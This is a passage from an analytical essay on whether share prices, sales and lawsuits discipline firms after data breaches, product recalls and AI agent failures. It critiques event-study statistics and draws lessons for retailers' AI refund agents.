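Insurance exclusions affect rich and poor firms differently. A large retailer without cover has to pay for its agent's mistakes itself, which gives it more reason to prevent them. A start-up worth $5m can still lose only $5m if it has no cover. Its victims lose the insurer's payment, and no insurer inspects its agent.

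### Objections to relying on the law

Lawsuits are slow. In the financial cases that Shapira cites, plaintiffs filed suit an average of 150 days after the news. In the mid-1990s Disney hired the executive who received the severance package, and the judgment came in 2005. A vendor would have replaced its agent many times in that period, so buyers would learn little from the judgment about the product on sale, though perhaps something about the people who run the company.

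Fear of lawsuits can also keep useful products off the market, as the vaccine case suggested. Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose a partial remedy for innovations that benefit society more than they benefit the firm. Regulators would assess the risk in advance and set safety standards, and firms that complied would face lower damages or none. On Shapira's account, one drawback is that victims who can't win damages are unlikely to sue, so the documents stay in the firm's files.

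Liability may even penalise firms for recording safety problems. The documents that damaged Odwalla existed because somebody had put the warnings in writing. A retailer that tests whether its agent leaks addresses and records every failure creates evidence against itself, which a retailer that never tests avoids. If courts treat such records as proof of guilt, firms will keep fewer of them and find it harder to fix their agents. Courts can reduce this risk by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself. Compulsory audits also help, because firms can no longer choose whether their agents are checked.

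## What share prices show after data breaches

If a shop's refund agent sends customers' addresses to strangers, the shop has had a data breach. Researchers have been measuring how breaches affect share prices for more than twenty years. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) uses breaches to study reputation because they can damage it without revealing much about the quality of a firm's products. Its example is a 2014 breach of staff records at Coca-Cola by a disgruntled employee, which did not affect the drinks. But a refund agent is part of the service a shop sells, so investors may react more strongly when it leaks addresses than they do to an ordinary breach.

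Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) ran one of the first event studies of security breaches and found only limited evidence that breaches lowered share prices overall. According to the summary in *Investigating the Impact of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches on Organizational Performance* (2007), the study covered 43 incidents from 1995 to 2000. Shares fell significantly when outsiders reached confidential data, but did not react to other kinds of breach.

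Dozens of similar studies followed, with conflicting results. A meta-analysis pooled 63 of them, covering 20,936 announcements, and found that share prices fell significantly. The fall varied with the type of breach, its date, the country and the size of the firm. Pooling reduces the effect of random error in individual studies, but it can't remove a mistake that many of them share.

### Two corrections that remove the result

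Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, argue that earlier studies made two such mistakes. Their paper is a later version of the study used above to illustrate the method, which covered 167 cyber incidents at North American firms. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.89 per cent when they compared each share with its own usual return, and −0.74 per cent when they also allowed for market movements. These averages are close to those in earlier studies, but Maréchal and colleagues doubt that they differ reliably from zero.

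One mistake is to estimate normal variation only from the quiet months before a breach. Bad news lowers a share price and also makes it more volatile, because investors disagree about how serious the breach is and trade on each new report. A researcher who ignores this extra movement, called event-induced variance, will mistake some of it for an effect. In the earlier example, an average fall of 1.3 per cent over sixteen incidents just passed the usual significance test. If volatility doubles around the news, the standard error doubles too, and the same fall could easily be chance.

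The other mistake is to count related incidents as independent evidence. Most of the firms in the sample are technology firms, whose shares often rise and fall together. If ten of them report breaches during a bad month for technology shares, the ten falls tell researchers much less than ten unrelated falls would. When the abnormal returns of *n* firms have an average correlation of *r*, the standard error has to grow by a factor of

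√(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For 126 of the incidents, at 48 firms, Maréchal and colleagues could analyse all the shares over the same period. The average correlation between the shares was only 0.012, but with 48 firms even that makes the uncertainty a quarter larger than if the shares were uncorrelated, since √(1 + 47 × 0.012) is 1.25.

The average loss for these 126 incidents was 0.84 per cent. Before any correction, this was 2.58 times its standard error, above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Correcting for correlation lowers the ratio to 2.10, and also correcting for volatility lowers it to 1.23, below the threshold. None of the paper's overall averages is statistically significant after both corrections.

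The uncorrected evidence was also weaker than Maréchal and colleagues suggest. They write that it was significant well below the 1 per cent level, but in their table the ratio for all 167 incidents is between 1.86 and 1.95, which is too low to be significant even at the 5 per cent level. The best estimate is still a loss of a little under 1 per cent. Chance could have produced that estimate, but this doesn't show that the true loss is zero.

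Maréchal and colleagues then split the incidents into eleven types. Only data breaches stood out, with an average loss of 1.3 per cent, or $1.9bn. A few enormous firms pull up that dollar average, and the median loss was $105m. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's systems and demand payment, had no detectable effect. Maréchal and colleagues suggest this is because a firm with good backups can restore its systems.

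The result for data breaches is probably more than luck, because it passed the 5 per cent test in the smaller sample and Campbell and colleagues had found much the same pattern two decades earlier. In the full sample, however, it passed only at the 10 per cent level, where about one of the eleven types tested would be expected to pass by luck. Maréchal and colleagues also report the double correction only for the overall average, not for data breaches alone.

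The 5.2 per cent loss for health firms is less certain, because it isn't statistically significant and, judging by the dollar figures, is based on only about ten incidents. In the smaller sample, the estimate for health firms is positive, but there is an estimated loss of 7.1 per cent for health firms that suffer data breaches. Investors may expect patients to be especially upset about stolen medical records. They may also expect penalties under US health privacy law, which would be direct costs.

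### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have found losses ranging from zero to several per cent. *The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company Value in European Markets* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2021) studied European firms and summarised a much larger US study by Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019). *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) and *HACKED* (Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) both took their incidents from RepRisk, a company that tracks bad publicity about firms. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) counted only attacks in which outsiders took personal information. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), whose result Maréchal and colleagues cite, followed share prices for a year.

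| Study | Incidents | Period measured | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | 44 European breaches | Three days | +0.1%, not significant |
| Richardson, Smith and Watson | 827 US breaches | Days around the news | A loss of less than 0.3% |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | 1,716 attacks and privacy violations worldwide | Two days | −0.24% (daily average) |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 reports of attacks on US firms | Three days | −0.30% |
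| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 attacks on US firms | Three days | −0.84% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 North American cyber incidents | Three days | −0.74% to −0.89%, not significant after correction |
| Lending, Minnick and Schorno | Large data breaches | One year | −3.5% |

Some of the gap comes from what each team counted. The RepRisk samples include many minor stories, and Akyildirim and colleagues kept articles in which the firm's role was unclear. Three-quarters of Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's incidents happened to firms that had already had one. Those firms lost 0.14 per cent on average, while first-time victims lost 0.79 per cent. Firms also lost more when national or global outlets carried the story (0.41 per cent) than when only minor ones did (0.05 per cent). Part of this difference must arise because big outlets cover big breaches, but it fits the idea that the penalty depends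 on visibility.

The finding that first-time victims suffer larger losses may not be reliable. Akyildirim and colleagues used the same news database and found the reverse, a fall of 0.16 per cent for first-time victims and 0.29 per cent for repeat victims. Kamiya and colleagues also found weak evidence of larger losses when a firm suffered a second attack within a year. A second breach is less surprising, which should soften the reaction, but it also suggests that the firm learned nothing from the first.

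The measured loss also depends on the benchmark. Richardson, Smith and Watson compared each breached firm with similar firms that had not been breached, instead of with the whole market. That understates the loss if the similar firms' shares also fall. Kamiya and colleagues found that competitors of an attacked firm lost 0.37 per cent over the same three days. The attacked firm's loss would have been roughly 0.47 per cent when measured against those competitors, instead of 0.84 per cent.

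A longer window includes damage that investors are slow to notice, but also the effects of everything else that happens to the firm. If a share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, its abnormal return over a year of trading has a standard deviation of about 24 per cent. A researcher would need around 180 independent breaches to distinguish a 3.5 per cent loss from chance. Even then, the breach may not have caused the whole loss, because badly run firms may both suffer more breaches and perform worse afterwards.

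Normal returns after a breach do not show that the share price has recovered. Akyildirim and colleagues report that returns were back to normal about ten days after the news. But a share that falls 0.5 per cent and then moves with the market has normal returns, and its owners are still 0.5 per cent poorer. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's cumulative figures are more informative. They show a loss of 0.39 per cent over eleven days and 0.19 per cent over twenty-one, neither statistically significant. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and stock market activity*, also found a short-lived fall after first-time hacks and linked it to a burst of investor attention, visible in Google searches.

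The studies also differ on whether investors have become more or less sensitive to breaches. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) found smaller losses after September 2001 than before. Akyildirim and colleagues found no significant reaction until 2016, and Maréchal and colleagues found no trend.

Much of this disagreement could be noise. The usual margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 0.6 per cent around Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's estimate of 0.30 per cent, and from about zero to 2.6 per cent around Maréchal and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 per cent for data breaches. A true average of 0.5 per cent would be consistent with both.

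### How much of the loss is reputational

Kamiya and colleagues tried to separate lost trust from direct costs. Share prices fell clearly only after attacks that exposed financial information, such as bank details or social security numbers, with an average drop of 1.09 per cent over three days. After attacks on other personal data, including medical records and emails, they fell by an average of 0.23 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two averages isn't statistically significant over three days, but it becomes significant when Kamiya and colleagues allow for other differences between the firms.

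Kamiya and colleagues added up the market losses from 75 attacks and subtracted what the firms were known to have spent on investigations, repairs, lawsuits and fines. The losses came to $104bn, and 99 per cent of that remained after the subtraction. The 99 per cent figure is too high for two reasons. First, they included only attacks after which the share price fell. If breaches had no effect on a share whose three-day return has a standard deviation of 2.6 per cent, the half of cases that happened to fall would still show an average loss of about 2 per cent. Second, they had cost figures for only 21 of the 75 attacks and counted the other 54 as if they had cost nothing. For the 21 alone, 93 per cent of the losses remained after the subtraction.

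A rough calculation avoids the selection problem. In a 2018 version of the paper, Kamiya and colleagues estimated an average loss of $495m across all the attacks, including those after which shares rose. Known costs averaged about $57m for the 21 firms with available figures. That leaves $438m, or 88 per cent of the loss, unexplained by known costs. The two averages come from different samples, but direct costs would have to be many times larger to explain the whole loss.

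However, lost trust doesn't explain all of the remainder. Competitors' shares fell even though they had done nothing wrong, presumably because investors now expected more attacks and higher security spending throughout the industry. The attacked firm faces those costs too. Investors may learn from a breach that everyone's data is less safe than they thought, just as they may learn from a refund agent's failure that the technology is worse than they thought.

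Reputational loss is hard to estimate for a single firm, as the retailer Target shows. Its shares fell 2.2 per cent, or $890m, on the day in December 2013 when it announced that hackers had taken the personal information of almost 70 million customers. It later reported $292m in breach-related expenses and spent $100m on better security, which leaves about $500m of the fall that those costs don't explain. Yet according to NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*, Target's annual earnings fell by $1.58bn, partly because it had fewer customers. Either investors underestimated the damage at first or some of the lost profit had other causes.

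Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Kamiya and colleagues. They found that firms that lose customers' data suffer no reputational penalty on average, so direct costs are the main deterrent, but that firms that lose employees' data do suffer one. The two studies may disagree because Tanimura and Wehrly included accidental losses as well as thefts, while Kamiya and colleagues left out accidents such as mislaid laptops, which are less likely to end in fraud. *Any Publicity is Good Publicity?*, a 2020 memo from the Washington think tank FDD, goes further and presents evidence that a publicised breach can improve a firm's reputation.

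Akey and colleagues found that share prices fell by 1 to 1.5 per cent around breaches and that survey ratings of the firms' brands weakened afterwards. They also found that the market valued breached firms less highly, relative to their assets, for up to five years. This is better evidence of lost trust than a three-day fall, but like any long-run comparison, it depends on comparing the breached firms with others that would have done equally well without a breach.

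In a separate study that Ford and colleagues describe, firms' share prices fell by around 1 per cent in the three days after their fines under the EU's data-protection law became public. Shareholders nearly always lost far more than the fine. Shapira's argument would predict this if investors learned something new about the firm from the regulator's findings.

Most cyber incidents cost the firm little. Romanosky (2016), as summarised by Maréchal and colleagues, examined more than 12,000 of them. The median cost was $170,000, about what a typical firm spends on IT security in a year, though a few very expensive incidents raised the average to $6m. One suggestion based on these figures is that firms spend modestly on security because breaches cost them little, and that this may be the right amount for them.

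### What a small loss means for discipline

Acquisti, Friedman and Telang used market reactions to ask whether firms have enough incentive to protect customers' data. A loss of 0.3 per cent could be enough, because a firm compares the loss in dollars with the price of a precaution. For the average firm in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample, worth $206bn, that loss is $619m.

In the earlier example, a $10bn firm was considering a $0.4m precaution that would lower the chance of an incident by two percentage points. If half of all incidents became public, the firm would break even on the precaution when each public incident cost it $40m, or 0.4 per cent of its value. Richardson, Smith and Watson's estimate is below that threshold, and Kamiya and colleagues' is about twice the threshold, so the firm would take the precaution only if the higher estimate were right. Ford and colleagues report that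 Richardson, Smith and Watson expected firms to leave their security spending unchanged unless breaches became far more expensive or regulators stepped in.

Averages can also leave out the worst cases. Ford and colleagues began with 45 breaches but dropped one, at the currency-exchange business Travelex, as an outlier. Travelex's abnormal return was −75 per cent over three days, and the company later went into administration, blaming both the cyberattack and the pandemic. Including Travelex would have turned the average gain of 0.1 per cent into a loss of roughly 1.6 per cent.

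A manager deciding how much to spend on safety should count outliers, even though there are good statistical reasons to drop them. If one breach in 45 wipes out three-quarters of a $10bn firm's value and the others do no damage, the average breach costs $167m. The $0.4m precaution would then save an average of $3.3m a year. A researcher who collected 44 breaches would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the disaster and concluding that breaches were harmless. Rare catastrophes could therefore discipline firms even if investors don't punish a typical breach, provided that managers take them seriously and expect to still be at the firm when one happens.

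Discipline also depends on whether investors go easier on firms that took care, and the evidence on this is mixed. Kamiya and colleagues found that firms whose boards had been monitoring risk before the attack lost about 4 percentage points less, though the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. If that is right, precautions both prevent some attacks and soften the reaction to the rest. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that firms with above-average scores for their data-privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more. They think investors felt betrayed. Another explanation, suggested by Klein and Leffler's theory, is that a firm with a better name has more to lose. Privacy scores are based on what a firm has written down, though, so a firm with a high score can still have poor security.

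Even an exact figure for shareholders' losses wouldn't show how much harm a breach did. Suppose a breach makes a million people each spend an hour replacing their bank cards, and their time is worth $30 an hour. The victims lose $30m, but the firm loses only $170,000 if the breach costs it the median amount in Romanosky's data. Security spending that is right for the firm would then be far too low for everyone else. A fall in the share price can also overstate the loss to society, because when customers leave for a competitor, the competitor gains the profits that shareholders lose.

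### What would settle the size of the penalty

A much larger sample would help. Three-day returns in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's data have a standard deviation of 3.8 per cent, so researchers would need about 5,500 independent incidents, seven times as many as that dataset contains, to estimate the average loss to within a tenth of a percentage point. They would also need to know when investors first heard of each incident, and to keep the most severe incidents in the sample.

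The bigger gap is in data on costs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* found no standard way of measuring what attacks cost, and Kamiya and colleagues had cost figures for barely a quarter of the attacks they used. Researchers would need each firm's costs in the same categories, after insurance payouts, and what investors expected those costs to be when the news broke. To separate lost trust from fear of further attacks, they would also need records of which customers, suppliers and staff left, compared with similar firms in the same industry. They would also need data on breaches at unlisted firms and on undisclosed breaches. Laws that make firms notify victims have revealed some breaches that might otherwise have stayed secret.

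## What share prices and sales show after product recalls

Firms that recall products have better records of their costs than firms that lose data. A drug maker knows how many bottles it has to destroy, and a car maker knows how many cars it has to repair, so researchers can compare the cost of a recall with the fall in the firm's share price. Economists did this in the 1980s, and their results became the best-known evidence that markets punish firms for unsafe products.

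### Twelve times the cost of the recall

The central study is Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). In the version they presented at a US Federal Trade Commission conference in 1984, they examined 32 recalls of drugs and medical devices between 1974 and 1982, choosing dangerous or large ones. They dated each recall from the first public sign of trouble and added up abnormal returns from four trading days before that date to five days after. They usually estimated direct costs by multiplying the number of recalled units by the wholesale price, which assumes that every unit was worthless.

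The firms lost 6.13 per cent of their value on average, about twelve times their direct costs of 0.53 per cent. Shares fell in 29 of the 32 cases. After the Tylenol poisonings of 1982, Johnson & Johnson expected to spend $100m on the recall, new packaging and advertising, or 1.35 per cent of its value. Its shares fell by 15.88 per cent, a loss of about $1.2bn.

Firms lost more when recalls were publicised. The loss was 3.76 per cent when the *Wall Street Journal* did not cover the recall and the product stayed on the market, and 6.36 per cent when the newspaper covered it. In the five cases where the firm withdrew the product indefinitely, the average loss was 12.18 per cent. Publicised recalls also had higher direct costs, which explains some of the difference.

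Jarrell and Peltzman attributed much of the excess loss to a loss of goodwill. If investors worried only about the recalled product, large firms with many other products should have lost a smaller percentage of their value, but they didn't. Their other evidence is mostly that they couldn't find anything else big enough to explain the fall.

Lawsuits are the obvious alternative explanation for shareholders' losses, and later events undercut Jarrell and Peltzman's main example against it. The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive device implicated in the deaths of some users. Its maker, A. H. Robins, lost around $150m in market value in 1974. Jarrell and Peltzman took the firm's legal costs to 1982, projected them to 1987 and arrived at $38m in 1974 terms, so shareholders seemed to have lost far more than the lawsuits would cost. But Robins filed for bankruptcy in 1985, and a court later estimated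 the claims at nearly $2.5bn. Even discounted to 1974 at the 10 per cent a year that Jarrell and Peltzman used, that is several times what shareholders lost that year.

Gerard Butters, a Federal Trade Commission economist who commented on the paper, pointed to lost sales as another missing cost. He estimated that withdrawing the drug Oraflex cost Eli Lilly $150m a year in potential sales, while its market value fell by roughly $500m. He still couldn't account for the losses after minor recalls, and suspected that investors overreact. Other investors wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake, because a share that recovers over months or years offers them only a small, risky profit.

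### The disputed car results

Jarrell and Peltzman also studied 116 large recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler from 1967 to 1981. Over the eleven trading days around the first newspaper report, the firms' shares lost an average of 1.60 per cent of their value, or about $200 per recalled car in 1981 dollars. General Motors spent only about $35 per car on recalls in 1982.

| Recalls | Average abnormal return, recalling firm | Average abnormal return, competitors |
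|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1974–82 | −6.13% | −1.17% |
| Cars, 1967–74 | −0.55%, not significant | +0.64%, not significant |
| Cars, 1975–81 | −2.48% | −2.40% |

The car results are less secure than the drug results. Ford is the only carmaker whose average loss is statistically significant on its own. Recalls of more cars did not bring detectably larger losses, as they should have if investors were pricing the damage. Each maker also had two or three major recalls a year, so investors must have expected some of them, and foreign competition and pollution rules were also lowering share prices. When Jarrell and Peltzman compared recall periods with the same firm's other trading days that year, the average loss shrank slightly, to 1.38 per cent, but remained significant.

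Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the question and found no statistically significant fall in share prices. Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate of 1.60 per cent has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so halving the estimate would be enough to make it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Most other researchers agree with Jarrell and Peltzman that share prices fall after recalls. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, list six studies of share prices after recalls, and all but Hoffer and colleagues' found a significant fall. Barber and Darrough (1996), in *Product Reliability and Firm Value*, studied three American and three Japanese car makers from 1973 to 1992. According to UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have Better Reliability Than U.S. Cars*, they found notable average losses for shareholders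 and significantly higher recall rates at the American firms.

Davidson and Worrell (1992), in *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth*, also found negative returns outside the car and drug industries, especially when firms replaced the product or refunded the price. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers 1,460 US recalls from 1990 to 2014, reports significant losses as well.

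The size of the goodwill loss is much less certain. Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (2021), estimates that reputation accounts for 8.3 per cent of a firm's value. In the model, buyers treat a recall as a sign that the firm made too little effort, so the price they will pay drops, then climbs steadily until the next defect. But Jovanovic fitted the model using Jarrell and Peltzman's twelve-to-one ratio, so any error in that ratio, which comes from the 32 drug recalls, also affects the estimate.

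### Did the customers leave?

If a fall in the share price reflects lost trust, sales should fall too. Jarrell and Peltzman cite an estimate that US sales of a recalled car line dropped by about 5 per cent in the month of the announcement, with no sign of a longer decline. They calculated that this would cost the maker under $2m in profit, yet the average recall took $141m off the maker's market value. Either investors expected a much greater loss of sales, or they were reacting to something else.

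Airline crashes make it easier to isolate customers' response, because airlines insure against most of the direct costs but can't insure against passengers staying away. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, estimated how far demand fell below its expected level after crashes. They found little or no effect before the US deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak evidence of an effect afterwards.

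Airlines' shares fell by 0.94 per cent on the day after crashes, according to a student thesis by Havelaar. The fall was statistically significant, but Borenstein and Zimmerman judged it quite small relative to the total social cost of a crash. Shareholders lost an average of about $4.5m per crash. A crash that kills 100 people does $100m of harm even if each life is valued at only $1m, so a $4.5m penalty would justify very little spending on safety.

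Aircraft makers lost more after crashes in which the aircraft was suspected of being at fault. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found an average loss of $21.3m after fatal crashes that raised doubts about structural integrity. Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits couldn't explain the whole loss.

Toy buyers reacted much more strongly than air passengers. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. The published version, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), counts 212 for 2007. Most of the toy recalls were for too much lead, and almost all the recalled toys came from China.

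Freedman and colleagues studied monthly sales of toys for infants and preschoolers. At Christmas, makers that had recalled one type of toy sold about 30 per cent less of that type. Shops had already removed the recalled toys, and 78 per cent of the toys recalled that year were no longer on sale anyway. Parents were therefore avoiding similar toys that had not been recalled.

This response depended on news coverage. Recalls with fewer than ten newspaper stories had no detectable effect on sales, while those with more than a hundred had a large one. But all the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so it is hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of the company's fame.

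Even so, parents did not turn against all of Mattel's toys. A maker's recall of one type of toy did not reduce sales of its other types, and makers with recalls sold more of their unaffected types than makers without recalls did. Parents may have reasonably judged that lead paint on a figurine was little evidence that an electronic learning toy was unsafe. They may also not have known that Mattel owned Fisher-Price. In either case, a large firm with many products could make up some of its losses through sales of its other products.

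A standard event study of thirteen recalls by listed toy makers in 2007 found an average abnormal return of −0.37 per cent over the three days around each announcement, which is not statistically significant. Yet shares in the toy makers that had recalls fell by 25.6 per cent between late May and the end of December, while shares in those without recalls fell by 7.6 per cent. Other news must explain some of that gap. But if investors lowered their forecasts gradually as the scare grew, a three-day window would miss most of the damage.

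### When rivals share the disgrace

Toy makers with no recalls also sold about 25 per cent fewer infant and preschool toys at Christmas 2007 than in 2005. A general slump is unlikely to explain this, because video-game sales rose by about 43 per cent between 2006 and 2007 and book sales were flat.

Jarrell and Peltzman had expected rivals to benefit from a recall, but found that they usually lost. Butters calculated that for every dollar of direct costs in a drug recall, the firm's own shareholders lost about $12 and other drug makers' shareholders lost perhaps $25 to $50. The firm at fault therefore bore only a fifth to a third of the industry's loss. Some of the rivals' losses may reflect investors' expectations of new regulation. After the Tylenol poisonings, for example, US regulators required tamper-resistant packaging from every maker of similar medicines.

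Jean Tirole explained how shared blame weakens incentives to be careful in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). When buyers can't see each firm's record clearly, they judge it partly by the record of its group. Other firms then bear some of the damage from a careless firm's behaviour, and a careful firm receives only some of the credit for its own. The group can also keep a bad reputation after the firms or people who earned it have gone, because newcomers whom nobody trusts have little reason to behave well. In 1990, buyers still paid about 5 per cent less for used American cars than for Japanese ones, although American quality had improved since the early 1980s.

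By Butters' figures, a recall cost a carmaker about $200 per recalled car and each of its two main rivals about $150, or $500 in all. Suppose better inspection costs $300 for every recalled car it prevents. The three firms together would gain $200, but the maker would lose $100, so it would have no incentive to buy the inspection. The three could agree on a common standard, and Jarrell and Peltzman suggested that industries might gain more from cooperating on design and inspection than economists had thought.

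If customers switch to rivals instead, the incentive is stronger. Suppose the recall costs the maker $400 per car because buyers go to its two rivals, which gain $100 each. The maker would now buy the $300 inspection, even though the three firms together would lose only $200 from the recall. A firm that avoids failures also gains customers when a rival fails, if those customers think it is safer.

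In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The scandal appears to have hurt other German carmakers rather than helped them. Buyers' valuations of their cars fell by an average of $2,057, and their annual sales were an estimated 34.6 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Internet searches and Twitter posts also suggested that the scandal had damaged the reputation of German carmakers as a group.

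Other firms' sales of toys based on the same character fell after one toy recall and rose after another. When RC2 recalled wooden trains from its Thomas the Tank Engine range, its Christmas sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5 per cent, and other firms' fell by 42.9 per cent. When Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures, other firms' sales of different Dora products rose by more than 40 per cent. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the difference came from how similar the other toys were to the recalled ones. Most Thomas toys are trains, while the Dora range included umbrellas and a toy kitchen, which parents could easily tell apart from the recalled figures.

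*Product Recalls and Security Prices* found that rivals' shares rose briefly around recall announcements, the opposite of Jarrell and Peltzman's result. Its sample is much larger and more recent, so customers switching to rivals may be the more common response to an ordinary recall. Rivals seem more likely to share the blame when they have a practice in common with the recalling firm, such as buying painted toys from China. Vendors that build refund agents on the same underlying model would be in a similar position if the fault lay in the model.

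Firms may also announce recalls close to those of other companies to draw less attention. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, some car makers time their recalls to avoid being the first safety story in the news, and other companies' recalls then follow in clusters. Meanwhile, owners keep driving cars that need repairs. In these cases, fear of a penalty affects when the firm admits the fault but may do nothing to prevent it.

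### Newer cases and software recalls

A near-disaster can still move a whole industry's shares. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in mid-air. Nobody died, but Kunkel and Beyer found that 19 aviation firms, including airlines and aircraft makers, lost nearly 5 per cent of their value. That is much more than the 0.94 per cent for fatal crashes, but it comes from a single event, so the 19 firms provide far less evidence than 19 separate accidents would.

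Car makers can now fix some faults by sending a software update to every car, and US regulators may still class this as a recall even though no owner has to visit a garage. In *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall*, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) use Tesla and Boeing as examples to argue that legal definitions of a recall have become inconsistent and may contradict the word's ordinary meaning.

Average share-price reactions are harder to interpret when many recalls are free updates that investors ignore. If nine recalls in ten are of this kind, and the tenth costs a firm 3 per cent of its value, the average loss is 0.3 per cent. A researcher could conclude that investors had become more lenient when only the mix of recalls had changed.

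Software recalls could also be a better test of the effect of reputational damage. When an update costs almost nothing to send, repair bills can't explain much of a fall in the share price, although lawsuits and lost sales still could. It is still unclear whether investors react differently to software recalls, so the newer work hasn't overturned the older findings or shown that they apply to AI.

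### What an agent failure lacks

Even a software recall has a named product, a regulator, an announcement date and owners whom the maker can try to contact. When an AI agent that handles refunds fails, there is usually no regulator with the power to order a recall, and therefore no public announcement. Driverless cars are an exception because road-safety law covers them, which is why Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled its driving software in 2023.

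Without an announcement, customers and investors may not learn of the fault on any single day. The agent might reject honest claims for months, and complaints might surface one at a time. An event study would then have no date to use.

The faulty product is also often hard to identify. Parents could avoid Thomas trains, but a shopper chatting with a shop's AI agent may not know which vendor supplied it or which model it runs on. Two shops can give the same agent different instructions, so it may fail at one and work well at the other. The vendor may also have replaced the faulty version by the time anyone complains.

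Affected customers are easier to find after an AI agent fails than after a drug is recalled. A drug maker rarely knows who bought a particular bottle, while a shop can record every conversation its agent has and every refund the agent refuses. The shop could contact those customers within hours, though it wouldn't reach bystanders who never used the agent.

The main problem with applying the recall evidence to AI agents is that agents lack a regulator. Jarrell and Peltzman inferred that the large losses from drug recalls must strongly deter drug makers from selling defective products. Butters warned that the drug results show what recalls cost firms under existing regulation, and that investors might react differently to defects without it. He added that a costly recall differs from a costly defect, since a firm that never has to announce its defects may never pay for them. *The Impact of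 Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, links larger car recalls to fewer later injuries, but those car makers also had a regulator watching them.

Car recalls suggest which faults firms announce voluntarily. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, studied the six largest car makers from 1980 to 1998. Makers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls, while the government started larger ones that tended to be less hazardous. If vendors of AI agents behave the same way and no regulator steps in, the public will hear mostly about faults that are cheap to fix.

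## What has happened to firms after AI failures

Many AI failures become public without a recall, because victims complain, journalists investigate or the company admits them. Researchers have begun to run event studies on these failures, but they have far less data than for breaches or recalls. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and could link only 2,230, about a quarter, to a company that files reports with the US stock-market regulator. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76 per cent of the 1,901 incidents they analysed, and ordinary share-price movements easily hide losses at companies that large.

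### Share prices after AI failures

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) presented what they describe as the first event study of AI service failures. They examined 120 failures at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. Small firms' shares fell more than large firms', and failures in later years did more damage than earlier ones. Investors reacted most strongly to inaccurate systems, then to unsafe ones, then to violations of privacy, and least to unfair treatment.

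The result for small firms may arise simply because the same dollar loss is a bigger percentage of a smaller firm's value. The reaction to recent failures may be stronger because investors have become less tolerant, or because firms have started to use AI for more important work. A chatbot that failed in 2017 was often a side experiment, while a later one might have handled most of a company's customer service. Song and colleagues published in November 2024, so even their latest cases came well before the agents of 2026.

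The ranking of inaccuracy above bias fits the theory that buyers discipline sellers. An inaccurate refund agent annoys the retailer's customers. An agent that wrongly rejects claims from people with foreign names harms fewer customers, and most of them will never find out why the agent rejected their claims. But the reaction to inaccuracy may reflect disappointment with the technology rather than lost trust in the firm.

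Ranking four kinds of failure with 120 cases is also hard. If there were thirty of each, and three-day returns had the standard deviation of 2.6 per cent assumed earlier, the average returns for two kinds would have to differ by about 1.3 percentage points to pass the usual significance test. That is as large as the average loss Maréchal and colleagues found after data breaches.

### Why five firms aren't enough

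Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) studied five US financial firms in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* and found an average short-term loss of 21.04 per cent after AI incidents. That is about sixteen times the data-breach estimate, and more than Johnson & Johnson lost after the Tylenol poisonings.

An average across five firms can depend almost entirely on one of them. If one firm lost 95 per cent of its value and the other four lost 2.55 per cent each, the average change would be −21.04 per cent. It would be the same if all five had lost about a fifth. In the first case, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a loss of 72 per cent to a gain of 30 per cent, so the average would be almost useless for predicting what would happen to a sixth firm.

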